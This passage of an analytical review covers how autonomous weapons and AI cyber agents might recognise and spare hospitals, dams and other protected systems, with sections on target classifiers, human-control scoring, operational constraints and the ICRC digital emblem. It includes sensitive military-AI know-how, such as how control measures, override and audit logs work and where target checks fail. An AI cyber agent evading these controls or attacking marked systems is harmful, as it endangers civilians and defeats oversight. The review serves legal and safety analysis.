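False confidence is harder to answer, because it concerns the people who use the weapon. Suppose that commanders wrongly approve strikes on 10 of every 100 protected sites they consider, and that the weapon recognises and spares four in five of those. It then hits 2 sites instead of 10. If commanders came to rely on the weapon and wrongly approved 50, it would hit 10, as many as would be hit without the software. Devitt and colleagues say that the software takes nothing away from what a human would do, but this holds only if commanders keep checking as carefully as they did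 without it.

Experimental evidence on how people react to such aids is limited. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 54 Australian trainee officers, who had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be holding a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera. Some films carried labels imitating those of an AI system, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels had no significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. The researchers then repeated the experiment with blurred footage and 27 others. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

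So the labels neither misled the trainees when wrong nor prevented their mistakes when correct. This slightly supports building a weapon that halts by itself, since it does not depend on anyone paying attention to a label. It is weaker evidence that people will not rely too much on the software, because Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used simple scenes that the trainees could judge by eye. A commander who sends an agent into a distant network cannot see the target directly and may well rely on the software more.

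### Learned perception with written rules

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) returns to the more ambitious aim of a machine that applies the whole law of targeting. Its design follows the steps NATO commanders take to plan an attack, from setting goals and analysing targets to choosing weapons and assessing the result, and it places legal tests at the steps where commanders apply them.

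It divides the work between two kinds of software. Learned models, such as neural networks, list the possible attacks, predict the results of each with their probabilities, and score those results for military advantage and for incidental harm to civilians. The scoring model learns from examples that humans have rated. Explicit rules then accept or reject each attack:

- If two targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one whose attack would cause less harm.
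- Reject any attack for which harm divided by advantage exceeds a fixed limit.
- Among the possible ways of attacking, choose the one with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

Further filters remove attacks that a treaty forbids or that do not serve the commander's goals, and the system ranks the rest by military advantage. Suppose the limit on the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.5, and an attack on the substation scores 10 for advantage. If the models score the harm to the hospital's patients at 4, the ratio is 0.4 and the attack passes. If they score it at 6, the attack fails, and a reviewer can see which rule rejected it. Kwik and colleagues chose this division of work to make decisions transparent, because the law requires commanders to account for their decisions and neural networks are hard to explain.

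But only the rules are transparent. Learned models produce the harm scores, and if they score the harm too low, an explicit rule will permit an unlawful attack. The law also sets no value for the limit. The rule for choosing between ways of attacking is also disputable, because it selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, even if another attack would do less harm. For example, it selects an attack with a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 (a ratio of 0.4) over one with a harm of 2 and an advantage of 4 (a ratio of 0.5), although the first does twice the harm. Kwik and colleagues defend this kind of balancing by arguing that commanders need not give up too much military advantage to reduce harm.

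The design's target analysis includes the duty to verify that a target, such as a hospital, has no special protection, but none of the rule modules it lists tests for this separately. The filter for treaty requirements would be the natural place for such a test, though the paper describes that filter as checking details such as the type of weapon and the timing. A developer would have to put the hospital test before the ratios, because an attacker may not weigh a protected hospital against military advantage at any ratio.

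Kwik and colleagues did not build such a system and do not claim that one is feasible. They expect some recognition tasks, such as telling fighters from civilians, to remain very difficult, and others, such as telling military from civilian aircraft, to become practical soon.

### Operational constraints for cyber agents

Proposals written for cyber agents are more modest. Legal scholars suggest operational constraints, meaning limits that developers set before launch on what an agent may act against, for how long and with what effect. Many of them come from the debate about autonomous weapons in general. Coco and Dias, for example, would have AI systems shut down after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades, let humans take over safely, and require a minimum accuracy before the machine acts. Applied to the supply network in the opening case, the main constraints might work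 as follows:

| Constraint | What the agent checks, and when | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Before each action, whether the system matches a description of the intended military target | A hospital uses the same commercial software as the army |
| Expiry | Throughout, whether the approved period has ended | The hospital moves its records to the server on the first day |
| Shutdown on a degraded safety feature | Throughout, whether, say, the link to the operator still works | The feature is faulty but reports that it is working |
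| Minimum accuracy | Before acting, whether its identification is reliable enough | Developers measured accuracy on networks unlike this one |

A target profile describes what the agent may attack, and the agent refuses to attack anything that doesn't match, including hospitals nobody knew about. This is a considerable advantage over an exclusion list, which doesn't protect a hospital that is missing from it. A profile may be enough when the target is as distinctive as a military radar's control software. It isn't enough for an ordinary database server, because a profile loose enough to match the army's server will probably match a hospital's too.

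The other constraints do not identify protected systems. An expiry date limits how outdated the planners' information can become, and a shutdown rule stops the agent from continuing without a safeguard its commanders were relying on. Such limits are simple to program, and the Stuxnet malware had some of them. For AI agents, however, they are still only recommendations to states, and there are no published tests of how well a language-model agent would follow them.

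### A score for human control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, propose a way to measure how well a state controls an autonomous cyber weapon. They rate the weapon from 0 to 1 on five dimensions and add up the weighted ratings:

- Understanding (weight 0.25): how well the state has studied the system's behaviour before use
- Prediction (0.25): how far it can list the targets in advance
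- Override (0.30): whether a human can stop the system at any time
- Time (0.10): how long a human has to step in before an action becomes irreversible
- Audit (0.10): whether a body outside the unit can review a log of every action

The score then has to reach a bar that depends on the target:

bar = 0.7 × P + 0.3 × (1 − 1/R)

P is the highest probability that any one of the possible targets is civilian. R is the ratio of military advantage to civilian harm that the state requires. The formula describes a hypothetical system that only just complies. Its override rating is 1 − 1/R, which Nayak and colleagues link to proportionality. Its rating on each of the other four dimensions is P, which they link to distinction. With R set at 15, the threshold is 0.875 if the target is 85 per cent likely to be civilian and 0.98 if it is certainly civilian.

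All eleven real operations they rate fall far short, scoring at most 0.66. They also rate a made-up, well-governed defensive system with a legal review, full logs and a stop button. It scores 0.91, which clears the bar for probabilities up to 0.90 but not the higher bar for a wholly civilian target such as a hospital. However, three instances of a language model independently rated the same system between 0.80 and 0.82, below both bars.

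The weights, the ratings and the value of R are illustrative, as Nayak and colleagues state, and no court has adopted a ratio of 15. A weapon can also pass on its total score despite a low rating on an important dimension. One with 0.60 for override and perfect ratings on the other four dimensions would score 0.88, above the lower threshold, so Nayak and colleagues also require a check of each dimension.

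The formula fits the law poorly at the top of its range. A perfectly controlled weapon would score 1, above the threshold of 0.98, but using it to attack a protected hospital would still be unlawful. Nayak and colleagues accept that passing the threshold does not certify that a weapon complies with the law.

The score also does not measure a weapon's ability to refuse protected targets. None of the five dimensions covers whether the weapon can recognise a hospital, although a target list fixed in advance raises the rating for prediction. Stuxnet scores only 0.44 despite its built-in limits, because human control over it after release was poor. An agent with a reliable stop button and complete logs could score well and still wipe a hospital's server before anyone pressed the button.

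### What changes in a network

MinAI depends on a symbol designed to be seen from far away, but a network has no visible surface to mark. An agent finds addresses, software versions and file names. A hospital's database may use the same software as an army's and run on another company's machine in another city. The digital emblem is meant to mark protected systems, but until hospitals adopt it, an agent has to infer protection from indirect signs.

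Some of the best signs that a system is protected are inside it. A missile can examine a building from a distance, but a cyber agent may have to break into a server and read its file names to learn that it holds patient records. By then the agent has intruded on a medical system, and any changes it made to get in may have interfered with the hospital's work. A rule that lets the agent look around freely and refuse only at the last step would therefore fail to protect some hospitals.

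Any competently run hospital blocks intruders from its network, so the argument that humanitarian objects don't resist fails for cyber agents. An agent that treated a firewall as a sign of a military target would be most dangerous to the hospitals with the best defenses.

The failsafe also needs a new design. A missile can end its attack by flying on to an empty area, but an agent that halts on a hospital's server leaves its software there, perhaps with a change half made. Developers would have to decide in advance whether the agent should undo the change, remove itself or wait for a human. Each command it runs to clean up is another action on a system it has just recognised as protected.

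## Measurement studies: recognising a hospital or a dam from its network

An agent would intrude on fewer medical systems if its operators could tell from outside whose server it was about to enter. Internet researchers have worked on this problem for about two decades for reasons unrelated to war, such as learning which industries are slow to adopt security measures or whom to warn about an exposed device. The error rates of their methods give a rough idea of how well a target check might recognise a hospital or a dam.

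### Sorting networks by sector

The internet links many thousands of separately run networks, each with its own registration number. Telecoms companies, universities, banks and some hospitals run their own. *ASdb* (Ziv, Izhikevich and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that sorts the owners of these networks into 17 broad sectors and 95 narrower ones, using business directories, network databases and software that classifies websites.

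ASdb classified 96 per cent of a random sample of 150 networks that researchers had labelled by hand, and 93 per cent of its answers named the right broad sector. Accuracy fell to 75 per cent for the narrower sectors, which separate hospitals from laboratories and nursing homes. Ziv and colleagues counted an answer as correct if at least one of the sectors it listed was correct. That is lenient for a target check, which would need to identify which one was correct.

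These averages are a poor guide to hospitals, because about two thirds of networks belong to technology companies. On a second sample, spread evenly across sectors, ASdb was right about 13 of 14 health care networks and 11 of 13 utilities. It did worst on government networks, getting 16 of 23 right. That category includes the armed forces, so ASdb was least reliable in a sector likely to contain many of an agent's lawful targets.

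In the random sample, all of ASdb's answers were correct where at least two sources agreed, while 60 per cent were correct where several sources conflicted. A target check could treat such a conflict as doubt and refuse the target, in line with the legal presumption that protects normally civilian objects.

Trained people also disagree about labels. When pairs of researchers assigned official North American industry codes to the same networks, they chose no code in common for 34 per cent of them, although they agreed on what type of organisation each one was. Some of a classifier's errors therefore reflect unclear boundaries between categories.

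Piotto, Beiró and colleagues (2026), in *Linnaeus*, built a newer classifier that includes a language model. They labelled 1,870 networks by hand, trained the model on 70 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They report recall and precision for each category. Recall is the share of real hospitals that the classifier labels as hospitals, and the rest are misses. Precision is the share of its "hospital" labels that are correct, and the rest would become false refusals in an agent.

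| Category | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 18 broad categories | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Health | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Hospitals | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Energy and utilities | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The perfect recall for hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test covered only about eight of the 27 hospitals in the sample. A classifier that misses one hospital in ten would still find all eight about 43 per cent of the time. Linnaeus also works in two stages, first picking out health networks and then separating hospitals from insurers. The recall figure seems to leave out mistakes from the first stage, which missed about one health network in 16.

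Utilities were much harder to identify, and the classifier missed about a third of them. Linnaeus also has no category for dams or nuclear power stations. Its category for energy and utilities includes organisations as different as water suppliers and ExxonMobil, so an agent could not tell that it had reached a dam even from a correct label.

Piotto and colleagues found many wrong labels in ASdb's published data. The chipmaker Nvidia was labelled as a museum, and Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, as a government body. Their own classifier's recall for health care was 69 per cent when they trained and tested it on ASdb's labels, and 94 per cent after they corrected the labels by hand. Developers who turned a public dataset into an exclusion list without checking it would import such errors. Developers would also have to decide what the agent should do when a network has no label,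 since Linnaeus gave none to 26,469 of the 118,695 networks it processed.

### When the owner of the network is not the user

Many organisations don't run a network of their own. Gouda, Dainotti and Testart (2025), in *Prefix2Org*, matched blocks of internet addresses directly to organisations and found that 21 per cent of the organisations had no network number. A classifier that sorts whole networks will assign such an organisation's systems to its internet provider. For 31.7 per cent of address blocks in IPv4, the older and still common address format, the user was a customer of the organisation that controlled the block.

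Gouda and colleagues matched 99 per cent of the address blocks to the right organisation where they could check their results. But they could check only 9.3 per cent of the IPv4 addresses in use, mostly those of large technology companies and American academic institutions. They also emailed 82 small organisations, and the five that replied all confirmed the match. A rural clinic is more like the 77 that did not reply than like a large technology company, so the 99 per cent figure may not hold for clinics. A correct match also gives only a name, and someone still has to know that the name belongs to a hospital.

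Often the records don't even contain the organisation's name. If a hospital rents a server in a commercial data centre, the records may list only the company that runs the data centre. *WHOactuallyIS?* (2025) points out that with smaller hosting companies, a website's domain name, IP address and network may all have different owners and operators. For the server in the opening case, an accurate lookup might return "hosting company", which would not help the agent decide whether to refuse the target.

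Outsourcing causes a similar error with larger consequences. Suppose a software company keeps the patient records of 40 hospitals on its own servers. A classifier would correctly label the owner as a software company, and an agent that relied on the label would not refuse to attack the servers. The attack could harm patients in all 40 hospitals.

University hospitals raise the opposite problem, a label that covers too much. If a teaching hospital shares its university's network, "education" correctly describes the owner but doesn't show that the hospital is there. Linnaeus can give a network more than one label, but did so for only about 11 per cent of the networks it labelled. Even "education and health" would not show which servers belong to the hospital. An agent could refuse to attack any of the network, but that would also spare any military laboratory on the same campus.

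Ownership records also go out of date. Ziv and colleagues found that 4 per cent of all registered networks changed their ownership details at least once between October 2020 and February 2021. Not every change means a new owner, but planners who compiled a list at the start of a long war would need to correct it regularly. Chen, Bischof and colleagues (2023) warn in *Improving the Inference of Sibling Autonomous Systems* that inaccurate registry data can badly distort the standard map of networks to organisations, especially where one organisation owns several networks. Gouda and colleagues also identify mergers and subsidiaries with unrelated names as sources of error. A hospital that a chain bought last year may still appear under its old name, or under the name of a holding company that does not sound medical.

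### Control equipment on mobile connections

Dams, waterworks and power stations depend on industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. The American company Censys regularly surveys such systems on the public internet. According to its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), about 134,000 are exposed worldwide, about 70 per cent of them on consumer and mobile networks. For equipment on a mobile connection, the registration data often names the telecoms company instead of the utility or factory that operates the equipment. A researcher who wants to warn the operator may be able to reach only the telecoms company, which has no authority over the equipment.

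The 70 per cent figure measures where the equipment connects, not the share of owners that Censys failed to identify, since some equipment on mobile networks can still be traced and some equipment elsewhere cannot. In its earlier *Research Report* (2024), on more than 40,000 control devices in the United States, Censys wrote that it was impossible to determine the sector or owner of many of them, but gave no rate. More than half of the devices used protocols for building controls, such as heating, so an agent could not assume that an unidentified controller belonged to a utility.

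The sector is sometimes recognisable even when the owner is not. Censys' *The 2024 State of the Internet Report* (2024) classed 34 per cent of the operator screens it analysed as related to water or wastewater. An agent that knew the sector could refuse the target without knowing which town the equipment served.

The operator may not know about the connection either. Censys reports that the US cyber security agency CISA warned of this in July 2026, after attacks on water systems led to boil-water notices. CISA said contractors or suppliers may have installed mobile modems that appear in no inventory. So a utility that wanted to give attackers a complete list of its protected equipment might be unable to compile one. If a town's pump controller was connected through such a modem, an agent that checked only the registered owner of its network address would find a phone company and proceed with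 the attack.

### Who owns a system and who depends on it

A perfect directory of every system's owner and user would settle most cases involving hospitals, because the law protects medical units as such. Much of the rest of the law depends on what would happen to people if the system stopped, which an agent could not learn from the directory.

A water company's billing server and the controller that keeps a town's pumps running may have the same owner and sector label. Disabling the server delays some payments, but disabling the controller may leave the town without drinking water. Similarly, an ownership record would not distinguish a dam operator's payroll office from its floodgates.

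Civilians may also depend on systems owned by someone else. An ambulance service may dispatch its crews through a telecoms company's telephone exchange, and an army's water treatment plant may also supply the neighbouring villages. In the substation case, the owner is an electricity company, and a correct label would not show that the hospital's generators had failed during the last power cut.

ASdb, Linnaeus and Prefix2Org do not measure who depends on a network, so their accuracy figures don't show how well an agent could estimate civilian harm. Grid engineers know which lines supply which districts, and hospitals know how long their fuel lasts, but an attacker would have to obtain those facts from the enemy's side and keep them current. Identifying the owner can therefore support a rule such as "do not touch hospitals", but a proportionality assessment also needs separate evidence about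 who relies on the system.

### The error rates applied to 10,000 systems

Over a whole campaign, an agent might reach 10,000 systems, rather than the 1,000 servers in the earlier example. If 200 were protected and 9,800 were lawful targets, a target check with the same 95 per cent accuracy on both would miss 10 protected systems. The agent would refuse to attack 680 systems, 190 of them correctly and 490 (72 per cent) by mistake.

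These rates are assumptions. Some of the published rates for Linnaeus are higher and some are lower. Its hospital figures are consistent with finding all eight hospitals and raising one false alarm among about 550 other networks. Its figures for energy and utilities are consistent with finding 13 of 19 and raising six false alarms. The table applies each pair of rates to the same 10,000 systems.

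| Rates used | Protected systems missed | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 95% recognised, 5% wrongly flagged | 10 | 190 | 490 | 72% |
| Linnaeus on hospitals | 0 | 200 | 18 | 8% |
| Linnaeus on energy and utilities | 63 | 137 | 108 | 44% |

There are good reasons to doubt that the hospital results would hold in a real operation, though if they did, false refusals would hardly be a problem. The results come from about eight hospitals, all large enough to run their own networks, while an agent would mostly meet single servers, many of them rented. Protected systems may also be rarer than assumed. If there were only 20 among the 10,000, the assumed rates would give 19 correct refusals and 499 false ones.

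The ten misses in the first row are protected systems that the agent goes on to attack. An agent can reach far more systems than a human team could, and at a 95 per cent success rate the number of misses grows in proportion. The misses are also likely to be clustered. If the check does not recognise a company that hosts records for clinics, it will miss every clinic that uses the company, and running the check again will give the same wrong answer. Malware has hit hospitals by mistake before, and this check would reduce such mistakes but not eliminate them.

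Operators would see the agent halt 680 times and find on inspection that 490 of those halts were unnecessary. They might never learn of the ten protected systems it missed, because it did not halt for them. An operator with a deadline would be tempted to switch the check off, which would raise the number of protected systems attacked from 10 to 200.

Human review reduces false refusals, but it takes time and allows more attacks on protected systems. At five minutes per refusal, reviewing 680 refusals takes about 57 hours. If reviewers correctly release 90 per cent of the refused lawful targets but wrongly release 5 per cent of the refused protected systems, false refusals fall from 490 to 49, while the number of protected systems attacked rises from 10 to about 20. Better evidence would reduce false refusals without exposing more protected systems to attack. For half of all refusals to be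 correct with no additional misses, developers would have to cut the share of lawful targets that the check wrongly flags from 5 per cent to just under 2 per cent. Marking protected systems is one way to provide such evidence.

### Peacetime networks seen from outside

None of the studies cited here tests whether anyone can recognise protected status. ASdb and Linnaeus are designed to identify a network owner's line of business, which matches the legal classes only loosely. Of the 53 health networks in Linnaeus's sample, 26 belonged to insurers, which are civilian but not medical units. ASdb classes drug makers as manufacturers, although a store of medicines can be a medical unit. A military field hospital could reasonably go in either ASdb's military category or its hospital category. No sector label shows whether a private clinic has official authorisation, or whether a hospital has lost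 its protection.

The researchers also studied networks in peacetime, and most of the owners had no reason to hide. In a war, hospitals evacuate and move their records, armies rent civilian servers, and governments may withdraw or falsify registry data. These changes would probably make recognition from outside less accurate, but ASdb, Linnaeus and Prefix2Org provide no way to estimate by how much.

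An agent inside the network would have other evidence, such as staff lists and file names, that outside researchers never see. It might recognise a hospital that every registry lists as a software company. But an enemy who expected such agents could plant patient files on a military server. To measure how often an agent identifies systems correctly, testers would need a network of medical and military systems whose status they know, with some misleading evidence planted in it.

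## Prototypes and standards: a digital emblem that software can read

An agent would not have to infer that a server belongs to a hospital if the hospital could mark it. Medical services have marked their tents and vehicles with a red cross since 1864, but a server cannot be marked that way. The ICRC has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem, a mark that software can find and check. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) retells a scenario from the ICRC's report on the idea that is close to the opening case. State B's malware spreads among the computers that manage State A's military supplies. B's operators find that some of the systems carry digital emblems and belong to a hospital, so they change the malware to spare those systems.

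### From a question to a prototype

Two research groups worked on designs for the ICRC without pay, according to its 2022 report. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory proposed storing marks in the domain name system, the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. The Centre for Cyber Trust, run jointly by ETH Zurich and the University of Bonn, proposed the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM).

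Felix Linker and David Basin, who designed ADEM, explained the main difficulty on the ICRC's blog. If showing a digital emblem were as easy as copying a picture of a red cross, everyone would do it and the emblem would mean nothing. Cryptography alone does not solve this, as ICRC (2021) points out, because anyone can generate as many keys and signatures as they like. Someone also has to vouch for the organisation behind the key.

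The ICRC settled on ADEM after nearly four years of consulting states, experts and the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, according to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. Linker (2024), in *Problem Statement for a Digital Emblem*, says the ICRC chose ADEM because it marks digital systems and leaves buildings and vehicles to the existing physical emblems.

### How ADEM works

ADEM relies on digital signatures. An organisation keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. It signs a statement with the secret key, and anyone who has the public key can confirm who signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Linker (2026), in *ADEM Core Specification*, sets out the format. For the server with patient records in the opening case, the process would be roughly as follows:

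1. The hospital links its public key to its web address through a security certificate, which goes into public logs that anyone can inspect.
2. An authority, such as a state or a humanitarian organisation, signs an endorsement. It confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may mark its systems. The authority can limit the endorsement to certain addresses and cap the lifetime of each mark.
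3. The hospital signs the emblem itself, a short statement that names the server and gives a start date and an expiry date.
4. Before acting against the server, the agent obtains both statements. It checks the signatures and the dates, and whether the endorsement covers this server.

None of these steps needs a language model, so developers can put the check in the program that runs the agent's commands.

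The result is a grade, ranging from an unsigned emblem up to one endorsed by an authority whose key the checker already trusts. Developers have to decide which grade is enough to make the agent refuse. Linker suggests that military units might trust the keys of their own state and its allies. But an agent in enemy networks will mostly encounter hospitals that the enemy has endorsed, so if it required a trusted endorsement, it would disregard most of the emblems it found.

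A second endorsement from a neutral organisation would help, and ADEM allows an emblem to have several. Without one, the cautious setting is for the agent to refuse whenever an emblem passes the technical checks, whoever endorsed it, and for a human to review doubtful cases. The enemy could exploit this setting with a false claim, because a valid signature proves only who made the claim.

### No central issuer, removable marks and undetectable checks

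The ICRC rejects a single world register of protected systems because IHL leaves each state to decide who may use the emblems under its authority, even though a register would be simpler for an agent to consult. Samit D'Cunha and Mauro Vignati, a legal and a technical adviser at the ICRC, add that without a central issuer, the competent authority for each hospital can decide in real time when and where to show the mark and needs nobody else's permission.

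The drawback is that a dishonest state can endorse a military server. ADEM's public logs are meant to deter this. An organisation whose key is in the logs cannot show different keys to different people or later deny having used the key. A false mark is still possible, but the logs leave evidence of who was behind it.

Marks must also be removable, because a hospital may conclude that its mark is attracting attackers. The current requirements come from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) defines removal to mean that nobody should afterwards be able to determine that the system ever carried a mark. An expired emblem does not count as removed. Anyone who copied the emblem earlier may still have it, so designers must specify when it is acceptable for someone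 to learn of a mark after its removal.

A digital emblem must also let attackers check for it without the marked party detecting the check. Attackers will also check systems that turn out to be lawful targets. If a check raised an alarm, an army could use emblems to get early warning of attacks, and attackers would stop checking. A painted cross doesn't have this problem, because a pilot can look at it without the hospital knowing.

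An earlier proposal for physical weapons, *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023), lacks this property. It suggests that hospitals send out a radar signal. An approaching weapon would work out where the signal came from and check a database for a protected facility registered there. It would then send a radio signal to the facility and wait for an electronic tag to answer before breaking off its attack. That exchange would reveal the weapon to anyone listening. The scheme also depends on a database that the weapon may be unable to reach, and the paper suggests leaving unclear cases to a human. It reports no trial.

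They also propose reversing the system for people on the move, so that every portable weapon would carry a radio tag and anyone without a tag would count as protected. This would require every state and manufacturer to cooperate, and armies would have an obvious reason to remove the tags.

### Security proofs and their assumptions

Linker and Basin presented ADEM at a leading computer security conference. Their paper, *ADEM* (2023), defines three security requirements for an emblem: authentication, accountability and "covert inspection", which means checking for the emblem without being detected. Linker reports that the paper also contains formal proofs of ADEM's security. Such proofs model a system mathematically, specify an adversary's powers, and show that the adversary cannot break the stated properties. They are strong evidence about the model, but they do not cover an adversary with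 powers the model leaves out.

Liskij and colleagues, who include Basin, argue that the early designs leave out an important adversary, the party that runs the marked network. A network's administrator controls its names and addresses, so a mark tied to a name cannot prove which physical machine is behind it. A dishonest administrator could make a military machine appear to be the hospital's, and could also watch for anyone reading a mark.

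Their alternative, the Oblivious Digital Token, is tied to hardware. A neutral organisation such as the ICRC installs software in a sealed area of the device's processor, where the device's administrator cannot alter it. The software adds a signed token to every encrypted connection the device opens. An attacker who already has a program on the device can use the token to confirm that the program is running on a protected machine. The administrator learns nothing from this check, because the device sends tokens to everyone and the attacker's replies look like those of any other server.

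Liskij and colleagues set three goals and offer a proof for each:

- An unprotected device cannot pass as a protected one. They proved this with Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols against an adversary who controls the network and the device's ordinary software.
- Nobody can detect the check, not even the organisation that issued the token.
- The check reveals nothing else about the device that might help an attacker.

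They also built a prototype and timed it on a laptop, averaging 1,000 runs. Opening a connection took about 164 milliseconds with the token and 20 without it. A person loading a web page would hardly notice the difference, but it might slow a hospital system that opens thousands of short connections. The server that checks the token needed less than a millisecond of extra time.

The first proof depends on the sealed area keeping its keys secret. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from such hardware, and anyone who did so could copy the token to other machines. Many hospital devices have no sealed area. A missing or invalid token proves nothing, since someone may have tampered with it.

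A more basic drawback is that an autonomous agent must break into a machine before it can check the token, which is too late to keep it out of a medical system. Liskij and colleagues accept this as the only way to be sure which machine carries the mark. An agent can check ADEM from outside, which is better for the hospital, but this gives weaker assurance that the mark is genuine. Developers could use both, with ADEM to keep the agent out of marked systems and the token as a second check on machines it has entered by mistake.

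### Trials and the testing phase

ADEM has had at least one trial in a military setting. *Crossed Swords and AI* (2025), a presentation published by CIOR, an association of NATO reserve officers, lists ADEM among the innovations of that year's Crossed Swords exercise. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs the exercise, which NATO Allied Command Transformation says focuses on offensive cyber operations combined with physical ones. The exercise is a suitable setting because participants play the attackers who would have to look for the emblem. But the public accounts show only that the exercise included ADEM, not how often participants checked for it or whether they spared what it marked.

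On 9 July 2026, at CERN in Geneva, the ICRC showed a prototype it had developed with ETH Zurich. ICRC (2026) called the event the launch of the project's second phase, "from IHL protection to operational practice". According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, several national Red Cross societies had already tried the prototype, and the new phase of testing and refinement will take several years.

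Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* says that tests must still show whether organisations can deploy the emblem in real conditions and whether others can find, authenticate and verify it there. Microsoft also argues that machine-readable marks matter more as cyber operations become automated. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps humanitarian organisations with cyber security, told Swissinfo that nobody yet knows what the emblem will cost and that some organisations may be unable to afford it.

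The ICRC has continued to seek support from states for the project. On 2 November 2026 it presented the project at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, where it was selected as one of the event's "outstanding cases", according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). This is useful publicity in a country with large cyber forces, but it does not commit those forces to look for the emblem.

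### The work on a standard

An agent can honour a mark only if it knows where to find it and how to read it. If every state stored its marks differently, an attacker would have to search for each kind, and Linker warns that each additional place to look makes more work for the people checking. The ICRC therefore took the emblem to the IETF.

Participants in the early meetings could not agree on whether the ICRC's emblem should be the only use at first, and a journalist wanted marks for press equipment too. heise online's *DIEM* quotes Daniel Kahn Gillmor of the American Civil Liberties Union asking whether an emblem on an encrypted connection would protect the domain, the data or the computer. Developers would need the answer before they could program an agent to check for the emblem.

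The working group started in July 2025. It must first settle the requirements, then an architecture that describes how the parties relate to one another, and then the protocols for attaching marks to systems and finding them. In July 2026 the requirements were still a draft, which by then covered uses as different as hazardous waste, diplomatic bags and wetlands. Developers therefore have no finished standard to build into an agent.

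For now, the group's charter requires every emblem to identify its system by a full domain name. That works for a hospital's website or appointment portal but much less well for a database deep inside the hospital's network, and the pump controllers on mobile connections in the Censys surveys may have no domain name at all. ADEM's specification also accepts numerical addresses. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that emblems under IHL would benefit from other ways of being found.

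Domain names also make undetectable checking harder. In 2024 Linker argued that a marked system should send its emblem to everyone who connects, so that no attacker would have to ask for it. The 2026 draft gives the example of fetching a record for the domain name, a request that someone's server has to answer. Letting certain parties see the request may be acceptable, for instance if enough other people make the same request to hide the attacker, but each design has to specify who could detect a check and under what conditions. Rosenberg's *Digital Emblems* (2026), a personal sketch of a possible architecture, leaves anonymous requests to other specialists. It also calls lookalike domains an unsolved problem, because a secure record proves which domain it belongs to but not that the domain is the real hospital's.

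A technical standard would not by itself give the emblem legal force. The ICRC wants the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, to give the standard intergovernmental recognition. States would then have to write the emblem into IHL. They could amend Annex I of Additional Protocol I, which already covers signals such as the flashing blue light on medical aircraft, or negotiate a fourth protocol, which would take longer.

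Weeks after the 2024 Red Cross and Red Crescent conference encouraged work on a digital emblem, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of large technology companies, endorsed the *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*. The pledge starts from the assumption that most future conflicts will have a cyber component. D'Cunha and Vignati report that signatories promise to develop and distribute their products in compliance with IHL and to advocate wide use of the emblem. The companies' support matters because many hospitals rent their systems from them, but armed forces would still have to honour the emblem.

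### Proving that an attacker saw the emblem

Suppose an agent wipes a marked hospital server, and the attacking state claims that its agent found no emblem. Investigators would want to know whether the mark was there and whether the agent read it. An earlier version of the requirements, Deccio, Fainchtein and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, gave this problem two sentences in January. By July the working group had defined three levels of proof:

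| Level | What the proof would show | Compatible with undetectable checking? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The emblem was available and could be verified at the time of the attack | Yes |
| 2 | The attacker also retrieved it | Only if the attacker alone holds the proof |
| 3 | The attacker also verified it | No, according to the draft; only the attacker could produce the proof |

To prove that an attacker read its emblem, a hospital must be able to detect the reading, and an army could use the same feature as an alarm. Fainchtein and colleagues therefore treat the two higher levels of proof and undetectable checking as mutually exclusive. They require undetectable checking for emblems under IHL, which leaves the hospital with the lowest level of proof.

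That level would still be useful. If investigators can show that a valid emblem was available, the attacking state has to explain how its agent missed it despite the verification that Article 57 requires. A criminal case against an individual would usually also need evidence of what that person knew or intended.

An autonomous agent could supply the missing evidence, because it can record every emblem it reads and what it does next. But the attacking state would hold the logs, and it would have a strong incentive to produce only those showing that its agent behaved well.

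Removable marks complicate even the lowest level. If nobody can establish afterwards that a system carried a mark, a hospital that removed its emblem on Monday may be unable to prove that it was marked during an attack on Sunday. An independent witness that regularly recorded emblems could supply the proof, but its records would defeat the purpose of removal. The draft calls for designers to specify when it is acceptable to learn of a past mark, but does not yet resolve this conflict.

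### Soft targets

The most obvious objection is that a readable mark gives attackers a list of poorly defended victims. Duguin calls humanitarian organisations "easy targets", both for criminals who extort money from anyone they can and for states that oppose what an organisation does or whom it helps. An emblem is unlikely to deter either group. Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge that displaying one may sometimes make an attack more likely.

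Laurent Gisel of the ICRC replies that when the red cross was adopted in 1864, some people might have feared that marked ambulances would draw more fire than unmarked ones, but the opposite happened. The ICRC also consulted states and cyber security experts and concluded that a digital emblem would be effective, though Gisel adds that "time will tell". The comparison with 1864 is only partly convincing. A soldier then saw one ambulance at a time, while software can read marks in bulk and from another continent. Ransom gangs, which were absent from those battlefields, could also read the digital emblem.

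The better reply is that hospitals can remove the mark, so each can weigh the risk for itself. Many hospitals are also easy to identify already, because their names and websites are public. The risk is greater for a system that outsiders could not otherwise recognize as medical, such as a small aid group's rented server.

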